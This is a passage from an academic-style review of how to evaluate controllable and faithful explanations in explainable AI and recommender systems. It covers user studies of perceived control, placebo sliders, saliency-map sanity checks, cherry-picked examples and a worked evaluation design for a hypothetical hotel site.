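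The audience measure can also favor a text that is harder to read, because it checks for resemblance to health information for the public. By a standard readability formula, XstrAI's patient texts required about twelve years of schooling, while those from the simple Gemma prompt required about ten. A readability target is easier to check. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) assigned a target score to each requested reading level, from 30 for college students to 90 for sixth-graders.

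Vineis et al. and Musicco et al. measured both obedience and fidelity, but only fidelity to the explainer's output. They assumed that SHAP had described the predictive model correctly. Their systems also controlled the style or audience of explanations, not their subject. None of the four papers, including TalkToModel and XCF, measured whether the same written explanations both kept to a requested subject and were faithful to the predictive model.

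### When a model explains its own answer

In all these systems, the language model describes another model's prediction, and an evaluator can compare its text with a table of scores or rules. There is no such table when someone asks a chatbot to explain its own answer, so evaluators usually change the input in a way that should matter if the explanation is correct, and check whether the answer changes.

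Such explanations do contain some information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other language models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point gain in faithfulness, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

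Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, examined what happens when the user also specifies a length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, then checked whether each word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. In one case, calling a building "greyish" changed the answer, but the explanation did not mention the word.

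A longer explanation can mention more of the words that influenced a model's answer, but also more of those that didn't. Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 40 per cent of the influential words and 10 per cent of the uninfluential ones, and its comprehensive explanations mention 80 and 50 per cent. Siegel and colleagues plot these pairs on a graph and measure the area beneath the line that joins them, where 0.5 is the minimum and 1 is perfect. Either length alone would give 0.65, but together they give 0.71. The measure thus gives a higher score to a model that can adjust its level of detail usefully, but not to one that ignores the request. Because it combines control and faithfulness, a low score doesn't show which is lacking. Siegel and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions gave users control over length without clearly improving the trade-off between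 mentioning influential words and mentioning uninfluential ones.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, separated faithfulness from instruction-following. They asked language models to classify the sentiment of short posts and then explain the answer by naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing one word so that the answer would flip. When an explanation broke the instructions, they counted it as a failure to follow instructions and left it out of the faithfulness score. They also trained the models on explanations built around the word whose removal most affected the answer.

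Their counts of usable explanations, out of 5,000 posts, make it possible to calculate how often a request produced an explanation that was both obedient and faithful. These are the percentages for the larger of their two models, before and after training on the form in question:

| Requested form | Obedient | Faithful, of the obedient | Both, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 92 → 99 | 14.0 → 25.5 | 13 → 25 |
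| Blank it out | 26 → 94 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 3 → 19 |
| Change a word | 21 → 90 | 30.3 → 59.5 | 6 → 54 |

The faithfulness scores for the first two forms understate how faithful the explanations are. Many posts contain several words that point to the same sentiment, so removing even the most influential one changed the answer in only about 30 per cent of a sample of training posts.

Doi and colleagues also report that training a model to name words made its explanations more faithful in the other two forms. For blanked-out words, that result is based on very few explanations, because only 175 of the 5,000 followed the instructions after training, compared with 1,291 before. Even if all 175 had been faithful, they would be 3.5 per cent of requests, only slightly more than the 2.8 per cent that followed the instructions and were faithful before training.

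## Whether people feel in control, and whether they are

Researchers usually ask people whether they felt in control, because counting how often a system carries out their requests doesn't show this. The answers can be hard to reconcile with other results. Everyone who tested the topic terms in the paper recommender Semantic Sanity reported more control, although their feeds did not improve. They may have had more control, or they may just have liked having controls to use.

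### Questions, logs and tasks

In a typical questionnaire, participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I felt in control" on a five- or seven-point scale. The researcher combines the answers into a score for perceived control, which is how much control people say they have.

Software can also log which explanations people open, how long they read them and how often they change a setting. Logs don't depend on people's memory or politeness, but they are easy to misread. Someone who gets what she wants at the first attempt leaves the shortest log. If our traveller changes the topic of an explanation six times, she may be exploring, or she may have asked about the location each time and kept getting explanations about the gym.

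A third method is to give people a goal and record whether they reach it, as in the studies of TalkToModel and the email sorter EluciDebug. This comes closest to measuring actual control, but only if reaching the goal depends on using the controls. For example, a doctor's diagnoses can improve because an explanation is good, even if she can't change it.

### Control over the system

*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) draws on 29 papers to define the properties that a user study might measure. It defines controllability as "whether the user perceives she has some level of control over the system". Examples include reversing an action, correcting the system, filtering an explanation and asking a question about it.

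Control over the system differs from control as Nauta and colleagues define it, which concerns what the user can do to the explanation. A doctor who can overrule a prediction may feel in control of the system even though its explanation never changes. A traveller may be able to rewrite every explanation on the hotel site and still feel powerless because the site keeps suggesting the same hotels. A score for control over "the system" therefore doesn't show whether users can control the explanation.

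The framework also lists ways to measure each property, but the two for controllability don't fit its definition because they measure actual control, not perceived control. One is the feedback satisfaction ratio, which Chen and colleagues calculated for their conversational recommender using simulated users, who have no sense of control. The other is the extent to which a user can produce certain outcomes. The list includes several questionnaires for trust but none for controllability, possibly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues left out proposals to question users unless a paper supplied the questions.

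*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) applies the same framework to 82 user studies of medical systems. Only four studies covered controllability, compared with 33 for understanding and about 30 for trust. Two of the four used closed questions, two used open questions, and in one, controllability came up in the analysis of what participants said (some studies used more than one method).

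Eighteen of the 82 studies tested systems with some interactive element, which could be as simple as a filter or a pop-up label. Four studies covered controllability, but only two of them were among these 18. The other two used systems without interactive explanations, so their participants were presumably talking about something other than changing the explanation. In three further studies, physiotherapists could give feedback on the features used by a system that assesses rehabilitation. Controllability is supposed to describe this kind of correction, but none of the three measured it.

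The reviewers also looked for relations between properties, such as a correlation between trust and intention to use a system, and found 85 in 34 papers. They reported none in their discussion of controllability, where they mentioned only that people with more experience of a subject want more control over recommenders. The 2023 framework had proposed, based on earlier literature, that interaction increases trust and can improve performance. The review could hardly have tested either idea with four studies to draw on.

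### Weighting friends and musicians

Research on recommenders offers better evidence about what makes people feel in control. Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012), in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, ran an experiment with 267 adult Facebook users in the United States. They used TasteWeights, a program that recommends musicians liked by the user's friends. It gives each friend a weight based on how far the friend's musical tastes overlap with the user's, then scores each musician:

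score = sum of the weights of the friends who like that musician

If two friends with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 like a singer, the singer scores 0.7. A user can change the result by giving more weight to a friend. She can also give more weight to a musician she already likes, which alters the overlap.

The original program let people adjust the weights and inspect the results at the same time, but the researchers separated these steps. In the first, participants adjusted the weights of either musicians or friends, or skipped the step. In the second, they saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or a graph connecting their own likes, their friends and the recommendations. The graph was the explanation, and participants could click on it to trace the connections but could not use it to change anything.

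Participants then rated the recommendations and answered 29 questions, four of which formed a scale of perceived control. One of the four was the statement that TasteWeights was "very limited" compared with how the participant normally got recommendations, so disagreeing with it raised the score.

Both the weights and the graph increased perceived control. Knijnenburg and colleagues analysed the results with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. In their account, the weights and the graph made the program easier to understand, people who understood it felt more in control, and people who felt in control thought better of the recommendations. Adjusting friends raised the understanding score by 0.58 standard deviations, and adjusting musicians raised it by 0.39, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants answered questions about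 understanding and control in the same questionnaire, so the order of these steps comes from the researchers' theory, not the data.

The graph's effect is the most relevant to explanations, because the graph made people feel more in control without giving them anything more to adjust. People who saw it also said they already knew more of the recommended musicians, perhaps because a friend's name reminded them of hearing an album. People who knew more of the musicians felt more in control. A static explanation can therefore raise a score for perceived control, so a high score is not enough to show that users can change the explanation.

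The score also depends on the user, as participants who knew more about music felt less in control of the same program. The researchers suggest that whole bands may be too crude a unit for someone who likes one of a band's albums and dislikes another.

The logs and ratings are less favorable to the weights. People who had adjusted musicians spent about 11 seconds less inspecting the recommendations than people who had adjusted nothing, and those who had adjusted friends spent 23 seconds less. Both groups had already spent time on the weights, so their shorter inspection times don't necessarily mean that control made them lose interest. Average ratings of the recommendations, out of five, were 3.27 with no adjustment, 3.38 after adjusting friends and 3.15 after adjusting musicians. The difference between the last two was statistically significant but small.

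Knijnenburg and colleagues do not report how much the participants' weights changed the recommendations, or whether the changes were the ones people wanted. Participants set the weights before they inspected the results, so they had no earlier list to compare them with. If TasteWeights had discarded the weights, participants who saw only the plain list would have had little chance of noticing.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

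*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, examines the effect of settings that do nothing useful, using an interview study and an online study with an experimental social media feed. Some participants had a slider that was supposed to control how popular the posts were but showed posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

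When the feed did not match their expectations, participants often blamed themselves, whether the controls were real or random. This is a serious problem for questionnaires, because users who think they have misunderstood a setting are unlikely to report that it is broken. Outside the experiment, using social media controls made little difference to people's satisfaction, and many relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly.

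These results concern satisfaction, and someone can be satisfied with a feed without feeling in control of it. Hsu and colleagues, whose retest of the random slider came up earlier, measured both. They randomly assigned their participants to one of five versions of a Twitter feed, which each person browsed for a minute:

| Setting | Order of posts before any change | What the setting did |
|---|---|---|
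| None | By time | |
| None | Random | |
| Working slider | By time | Showed posts from one of seven levels of popularity |
| Random slider | By time | Showed one of seven random groups of posts |
| Swap button | By time | Exchanged the first two threads |

The random slider multiplied the estimated probability of feeling in control by 1.5, and the working slider multiplied it by 1.3. The plausible ranges were 0.98 to 2.0 and 0.94 to 1.7, so the experiment doesn't show that the random slider was better, or even that either had an effect. But people's questionnaire answers didn't indicate that only one slider worked.

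Another reason for caution is that only 28 per cent of the people with the random slider chose to use it. People who already feel in control may be more willing to try a setting, and the researchers could correct for this only partly, by adjusting for how much participants generally feel in charge of their lives.

The effect on satisfaction was much smaller than in 2018. The largest average difference between any two of the five versions was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues think the earlier design may explain some of the difference between the studies. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people more to read, which was useful even when the slider chose posts at random and didn't do what its label promised.

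Other evidence suggests that choice alone rarely gives people an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made participants feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances, although many earlier researchers had believed that people feel luckier when they pick their own lottery ticket. The exceptions arose because some participants already believed the options differed.

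This is compatible with the slider studies, because a label such as "popularity" gives people reason to expect the positions to differ. A slider from "simple" to "faithful" in an explanation tool also gives users good reason to expect a difference, but they may have no way to check for one.

A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of control when the only comparison is a version with no setting. Some of the increase may come from the presence of the setting or from the expectations its label creates. The retest suggests that this part can be small, so not every such score should be dismissed as an illusion. Its size depends largely on how easily the user can check the result. If our traveller asks for an explanation without the gym and the next sentence praises the gym, she will know that the control has failed.

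### What "I felt in control" means

Hsu and colleagues measured felt control with the statement "I felt in control" and a reverse-scored statement that attributed the feed to outside forces. Answers to the two statements correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.66 for their two statements about satisfaction.

A standard formula converts the correlation between two items, r, into an estimate of the reliability of their combined score:

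reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

For the control statements, this gives 0.72/1.36, or about 0.53. On the comparable measure that Knijnenburg and colleagues used, 0.70 is acceptable, and their four-item scale reached 0.84. They also checked that the control items were more closely related to one another than to other qualities in the questionnaire, such as satisfaction. Theirs is the better scale, but its scores still changed when people saw a graph that nobody could edit, so a reliable scale can measure something other than the power to change a result.

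The follow-up experiments in the 2025 study suggest one reason for the low correlation. Among 123 Twitter users who browsed their own feeds, those who had a slider reported more control on average even if they never touched it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that when people who left the slider alone reported control, they meant they could have changed the feed, while people who used it meant they had changed it. An evaluator should ask about these separately, with statements such as "I could have changed the explanation" and "The explanation changed in the way I asked".

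Researchers have few ready-made scales for explanations. In most of the medical studies in the healthcare review, researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Established questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale combine several properties in one score, so a tool with no controls could still score well. The review collects the questions that researchers had asked but doesn't recommend any, because few studies in human-computer interaction check whether a question measures what it is supposed to.

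### Separating the feeling from the fact

A study can separate the feeling of control from actual control by including a setting that looks real but doesn't work, and by recording what each setting does. For example, the hotel site might offer a slider between "reasons from my past bookings" and "reasons from other guests". The traveller can't easily tell which source the sentence "You will like the quiet rooms" is based on, but the site can record it.

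The researcher first asks every traveller which source she prefers, then randomly assigns her to one of three versions. The first has no slider, only a button that shows another explanation from a random source. The second has a slider that also picks the source at random. In the third, the slider works. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Version | Felt control, out of 7 | Explanations from the preferred source |
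|---|---|---|
| "Show another" button | 3.0 | 50% |
| Random slider | 4.0 | 50% |
| Working slider | 4.5 | 90% |

Comparing only the first and last versions would show that the slider raised felt control by 1.5 points. The middle row shows that 1.0 of those points came from having a slider to move, and only 0.5 from the slider working. Actual control, shown in the last column, rose by 40 percentage points.

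The "show another" button addresses the problem with the 2018 feed. Even a random slider gives people more explanations to read, which they might learn from. The button lets people without a slider read just as many. Hsu and colleagues included a randomly ordered feed without a setting for a similar reason.

Studies should also require every participant to use the setting, as the TasteWeights experiment did. When fewer than a third of participants use a slider, there is no evidence from most of the sample about using it, and the rest are self-selected.

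After the test, the researcher can ask people how they think the setting works. This adapts Hsu and colleagues' suggestion that auditors of social media compare users' descriptions of a feature with what it does. A traveller who says that the random slider found reasons in her past bookings has an illusion of control, which a rating of 4 out of 7 would not reveal. Asking questions before the test is riskier, because research on marketing has found that asking people about their expectations can strengthen the effect of those expectations. Asking travellers for their preferred source might similarly make them watch the slider more closely, so the researcher should omit that question for a random part of the sample.

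Such a study needs more participants than most medical evaluations have had. Studies in the healthcare review averaged 34.5 users, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Dividing 16 people among three versions would leave about five in each. The slider experiment started with hundreds of people and still could not rule out a null effect. The reviewers recommend a thorough qualitative study for teams that can recruit only a few clinicians. Such a team could watch each clinician try to obtain a particular explanation and ask her what she thinks the setting did.

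A non-working setting also deceives the participants. Hsu and colleagues think such settings are rarely ethical in real social media products, and in a hospital, a non-working setting could affect a patient's treatment. Researchers could avoid that risk by using past cases, and they could tell the clinicians about the deception afterwards.

The extra condition is most useful for settings whose effects are hard to see, such as the stability weight in the molecule explainer, which did almost nothing on one dataset. It is less useful for a request to leave out the gym, because anyone can check whether the next explanation mentions it.

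## What demonstrations and measures can each establish

A demonstration can make a control seem to work when it doesn't. For example, if a slider shuffles explanations at random, a presenter could move it until a suitable explanation appeared, then show the audience only that result. A program that counted every result would reveal this, but counts can mislead in other ways, and they leave out some of what people learn by watching a system in use.

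### What a few examples can prove

A single example can prove that a control can work, as when the hotel site drops the gym from an explanation at the traveller's request. It can also disprove the claim that a control always works, as NETE's failed sentiment changes did. A live demonstration also shows people what a control is like to use, including how long they wait and what happens when a request fails. An interface that lets strangers enter their own requests is better evidence than a printed case study, because the researcher no longer picks all the examples.

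Greenberg and Buxton (2008), in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, make a good case for showing an idea before testing it on users. They distinguish a sketch, which roughs out one idea among many, from a prototype, which approximates the finished product. User tests mostly find problems, and a rough version of a new idea has many, so it tends to do worse than a familiar design that people have refined for years. Testing may also lead developers to repair their first design when they should be trying others. One example is Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's 1963 drawing program, which greatly influenced computer graphics. Nobody evaluated it, and Greenberg and Buxton think it would probably have done badly because its controls were complicated and its display was poor.

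Sketchpad shows that an important idea can do without an early user test. But because it is a hand-picked success, it doesn't show how often such tests lead researchers to abandon good ideas rather than bad ones. Greenberg and Buxton also don't accept "hand-waving and slick demos" as a substitute for user tests. They expect researchers to explain at least what alternatives they considered and what problems they foresee. Their warning concerns tests with users, whereas a program can check whether an explanation mentions the pool without anyone having to struggle with a rough interface. Nauta and colleagues cite Miller's view that automated checks are especially suitable early in development.

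Greenberg and Buxton are just as critical of many controlled experiments. A researcher comparing a new interface with an old one tends to choose tasks that favour the new one, and she can probably find some. Her experiment then proves only that a favourable case exists, much as a demonstration does. Greenberg and Buxton accept this kind of proof for novel inventions, but for variations on established ideas they want tests that try to refute the claim. By that standard, a demonstration of topic control was easier to defend in 2020 than it would be now that chatbots will rewrite an explanation on request.

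### How many failures four successes can hide

A handful of successes is compatible with a high failure rate, even if the researcher picked the cases at random. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the relevant limit for small medical studies in which no patient has a bad reaction. If k independent cases produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is:

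upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After four successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 53 per cent. A control that failed 53 per cent of the time would still work all four times in about one of every twenty sets of four trials. Twenty successes lower the limit to 14 per cent, and 300 lower it to 1 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn doctors against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients were unharmed, and the same caution applies to a figure showing four good explanations.

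If the researcher chose the examples because they worked, they set no minimum on the success rate. Suppose one request in ten works on the hotel site. The chance that four random requests all work is about 1 in 10,000, but a researcher who tries forty requests will find four successes on average. Readers who see only those four can't tell this site from one that never fails.

Sharing the code doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical provider who says he always gives people the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, but who avoids any that would change sex, relationship or marital status, because these could reveal that the model discriminates. When the scenario was run on a standard dataset, an auditor who had the code and checked the first ten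 cases found nothing wrong, while one who checked the first hundred found eight in which the provider had withheld a better explanation. This is consistent with Carter and Woolson's formula, under which ten clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

Hinns and colleagues also found that randomness can hide the selection. They generated explanations with and without the forbidden features, using many random seeds. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so the selected explanations looked better by the provider's stated criterion. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixing the procedure in advance more than detecting selection afterwards. A researcher demonstrating a control could easily do this by announcing, before she has seen any results, how she will choose the examples.

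The limit also applies only to the kind of request the researcher sampled. Three hundred successes with topics chosen from a menu would not show what happens when travellers type their own questions.

### Explanations that only looked right

Saliency maps are a well-documented case in which convincing examples misled people. These maps highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps produced by several methods depended on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and drew the maps again. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with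 those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change considerably in both tests. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the parameters. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without access to the classifier. The outlines look like a sensible explanation because a person would also look at the edges of a bird.

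Inspecting the maps by eye was particularly unreliable for a method called Integrated Gradients. The bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the map also records whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, and when the researchers included this in the comparison, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

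Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use this episode to argue that researchers rely too much on intuition and too often assume, without checking, that a method represents the model faithfully and that the examples shown are typical. They recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels, and showing where an example lies in the range of all results. Above all, they want claims that an experiment could prove false. They consider proof that something exists weak evidence unless there were good reasons to doubt it, and they show how to improve a vague claim about neurons in stages, until it predicts the size of an effect and is set against another explanation.

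The hotel site's claim could go through the same stages. "Travellers control the explanation" is too vague to test. "Some explanations change when travellers choose a topic" is testable, but one example would confirm it. A better claim is that the site mentions a topic more often when a traveller asks for it than when the site discards her request. A stronger claim would also distinguish control from simply inserting the requested word. If the site looks for true reasons, it should give a reason about the pool when the pool affected the recommendation and none when it didn't. It will mention the pool equally often in both cases if it only inserts the word.

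Claims this specific would be hard to support for some methods that intervene directly inside a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to change a language model's behaviour by adjusting features found in its internal activity. The same adjustment often has different effects on similar inputs, or changes several behaviours at once. In one case it cites, a feature linked to the model's refusals in chat-formatted text did not generalise to web text. A demonstration on a few chat prompts would not have revealed this failure.

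### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The saliency tests also show how a measure can go wrong. Researchers began using them to rank methods, assuming that a map that changes more is better. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure random noise would score very well, because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost nothing in common. They also measured faithfulness by blurring the highlighted regions and recording how the prediction changed. On that test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

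Randomising a few layers may leave much of the model's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful map should not change much. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The original randomisation tests remain useful for finding methods that ignore the model, but they are a poor way to choose the best method.

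A measure of control could easily have the same flaw. If an evaluator scored the hotel site by how much its explanations changed after a request, a site that shuffled its reasons at random would score very well. Compliance rates avoid this by checking for the requested change, but a false explanation can still score well if it follows the request, as with the sentence about the nice pool. Following requests can also make a system less useful. The version of the conversational recommender ECR with a perfect satisfaction ratio was the worst at finding the right product.

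Even a measure of general explanation quality may be only weakly related to how people judge explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven popular measures with human ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* The measures included how many features a counterfactual changed, how large the changes were, and how many of the important features, as identified by SHAP, it changed. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals and selected 85 that covered a wide range of scores.

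The 167 participants each saw 12 counterfactuals, presented as tables with the changes highlighted. They answered five questions about each one, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from known examples of its predicted class with its distance from other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in people's ratings. The other six measures had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlations also varied by dataset. Several were negative for mushrooms, as strong as −0.64, while those for obesity were mostly positive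 and those for heart disease were weak and mixed.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for the mushroom dataset and more comprehensive explanations for the obesity dataset. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Unless the researchers reversed the scores, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred larger changes. Either way, preferences differed between the two datasets.

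Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and most predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals less accurately than guessing the average. In the heart disease example they describe in detail, the best combination used three measures and explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

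With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It also tested 126 correlations within the datasets, and about six of these would look significant by chance if none were real. The study is therefore better evidence against using one of these measures as a substitute for people's opinions than evidence that people have any particular preference.

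A weak correlation also does not show that the measure is flawed. Participants never saw the SHAP values, so they could not have known whether a counterfactual changed the features that mattered most to the classifier. They were judging plausibility, so their ratings should sometimes differ from a measure of faithfulness. None of the seven measures concerned control, but the same distinction probably applies to it. Evaluators will have to ask travellers whether they find a control useful, and test the recommender to learn whether the resulting explanations are true.

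### Cost, repetition and comparison

A demonstration takes almost no extra work once the system exists. An automated count takes more work to design but little to run, and other researchers can repeat it exactly if they have the code, the model and the requests. It can also cover far more cases than people could. Nauta and colleagues cite the observation that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many to evaluate in human studies.

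User studies cost more, though not always as much as researchers imply. Liedeker and colleagues paid each participant £2.75 for about 15 minutes, or roughly £460 for the whole sample before any platform fees. A study with doctors would cost far more, and designing any study takes time. Getting consistent results is a bigger difficulty. Participants in that study agreed poorly with one another, so the researchers needed many ratings to get a usable average. Nauta and colleagues also quote a complaint that user study results are "rarely replicable or even comparable". Other critics they cite say that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that describe the model more accurately.

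Automated measures of control are easy to repeat but hard to compare, because researchers tend to build each one around a single system. Li and colleagues could apply their original feature matching ratio only to NETE. ECR's satisfaction ratio requires a list of recognised concepts, TalkToModel's translation accuracy depends on its own command language, and the analysis of the molecule explainer works only for a system with numerical weights. Nobody can use these figures to decide which of the four systems gives its users the most control. A judgement of whether the next explanation did what the user asked would apply to all four, but the comparison would be fair only if the systems received similar requests.

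### A combined test for the hotel site

Suppose the hotel site's developers claim that travellers can choose what an explanation is about. Before testing this, they should write down what counts as success and how they will select the test requests. Success could mean that the site gives a true reason on the requested topic, or correctly reports that there isn't one.

They would then need two sets of requests. The first could be 300 requests drawn at random from a trial version of the site, with only one from each traveller, since several from the same person would not be independent. The second could be 100 deliberately difficult requests. For example, a traveller might ask about a pool that had no influence on the recommendation or about wheelchair access when the site has no information on it, or tell the site to leave out its main reason. The developers should report results for this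 set separately because it doesn't represent ordinary use.

For a baseline, the site would generate two explanations for each request, one with the request and one without it. Judges would then decide whether each explanation followed the request, without knowing which version they were reading. Human judges are slower than a word search, but they can recognise an explanation that follows the request without using the requested word. At 30 seconds each, a judge would need five hours for the 600 explanations for the random set.

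To test faithfulness, the developers could remove the named feature from the hotel's record and run the recommender again. If the predicted rating stays the same without the pool, the pool was probably not a reason for it. This test can miss an influence when another feature carries the same information, so the developers could also use the approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which checks whether seeing an explanation makes an observer better at predicting the model's answers in similar cases. Here, observers would see the predicted rating for a hotel, with or without the explanation, and then predict the recommender's rating for the same hotel without its pool.

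The developers could also borrow a test from Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the recommender's parameters with random ones and checking whether the explanations change. NETE would do badly on this test because its sentences barely depend on the predicted rating.

With invented figures, the results for the 300 random requests might be:

| Outcome | Request discarded | Request used |
|---|---|---|
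| Follows the request with a true reason | 45 | 195 |
| Correctly reports that no true reason fits | 0 | 30 |
| Follows the request with an untrue reason | 15 | 45 |
| Neither follows the request nor correctly declines it | 240 | 30 |

The site succeeded 225 times out of 300, or 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about five points. It would have succeeded 15 per cent of the time without reading the requests, so the control accounts for the other 60 points. An ordinary compliance rate, calculated by adding the first and third rows, would be 80 per cent. The developers could raise that rate to 90 per cent by replacing the 30 honest refusals with invented reasons, but the success rate would fall to 65 per cent.

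Evaluators should also look for side effects. If a traveller asks to change only the explanation, the hotel recommendations and predicted ratings should stay the same. The site should still respect her request in later rounds and restore the original explanation if she withdraws it.

The success rate doesn't measure how much work the control requires. If failures were independent, a traveller with a 75 per cent chance of success would get what she wanted within two attempts about 94 per cent of the time. But failures may be concentrated among certain users, as they seemed to be with NETE. The developers could therefore ask a few dozen travellers to obtain explanations of their own choosing, and record how many attempts each person makes, how long she takes and whether she gives up. They should then ask her whether the explanation changed in the way she wanted, because a control can work as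 designed without improving the result for its users.

Finally, they should publish every request and explanation, including the failures. They could choose the examples printed in their paper at random from each row of the table, so that readers see untrue reasons and ignored requests as well as successes. Readers could also use the complete set to see whether the 45 untrue reasons span many topics or nearly all concern pools.
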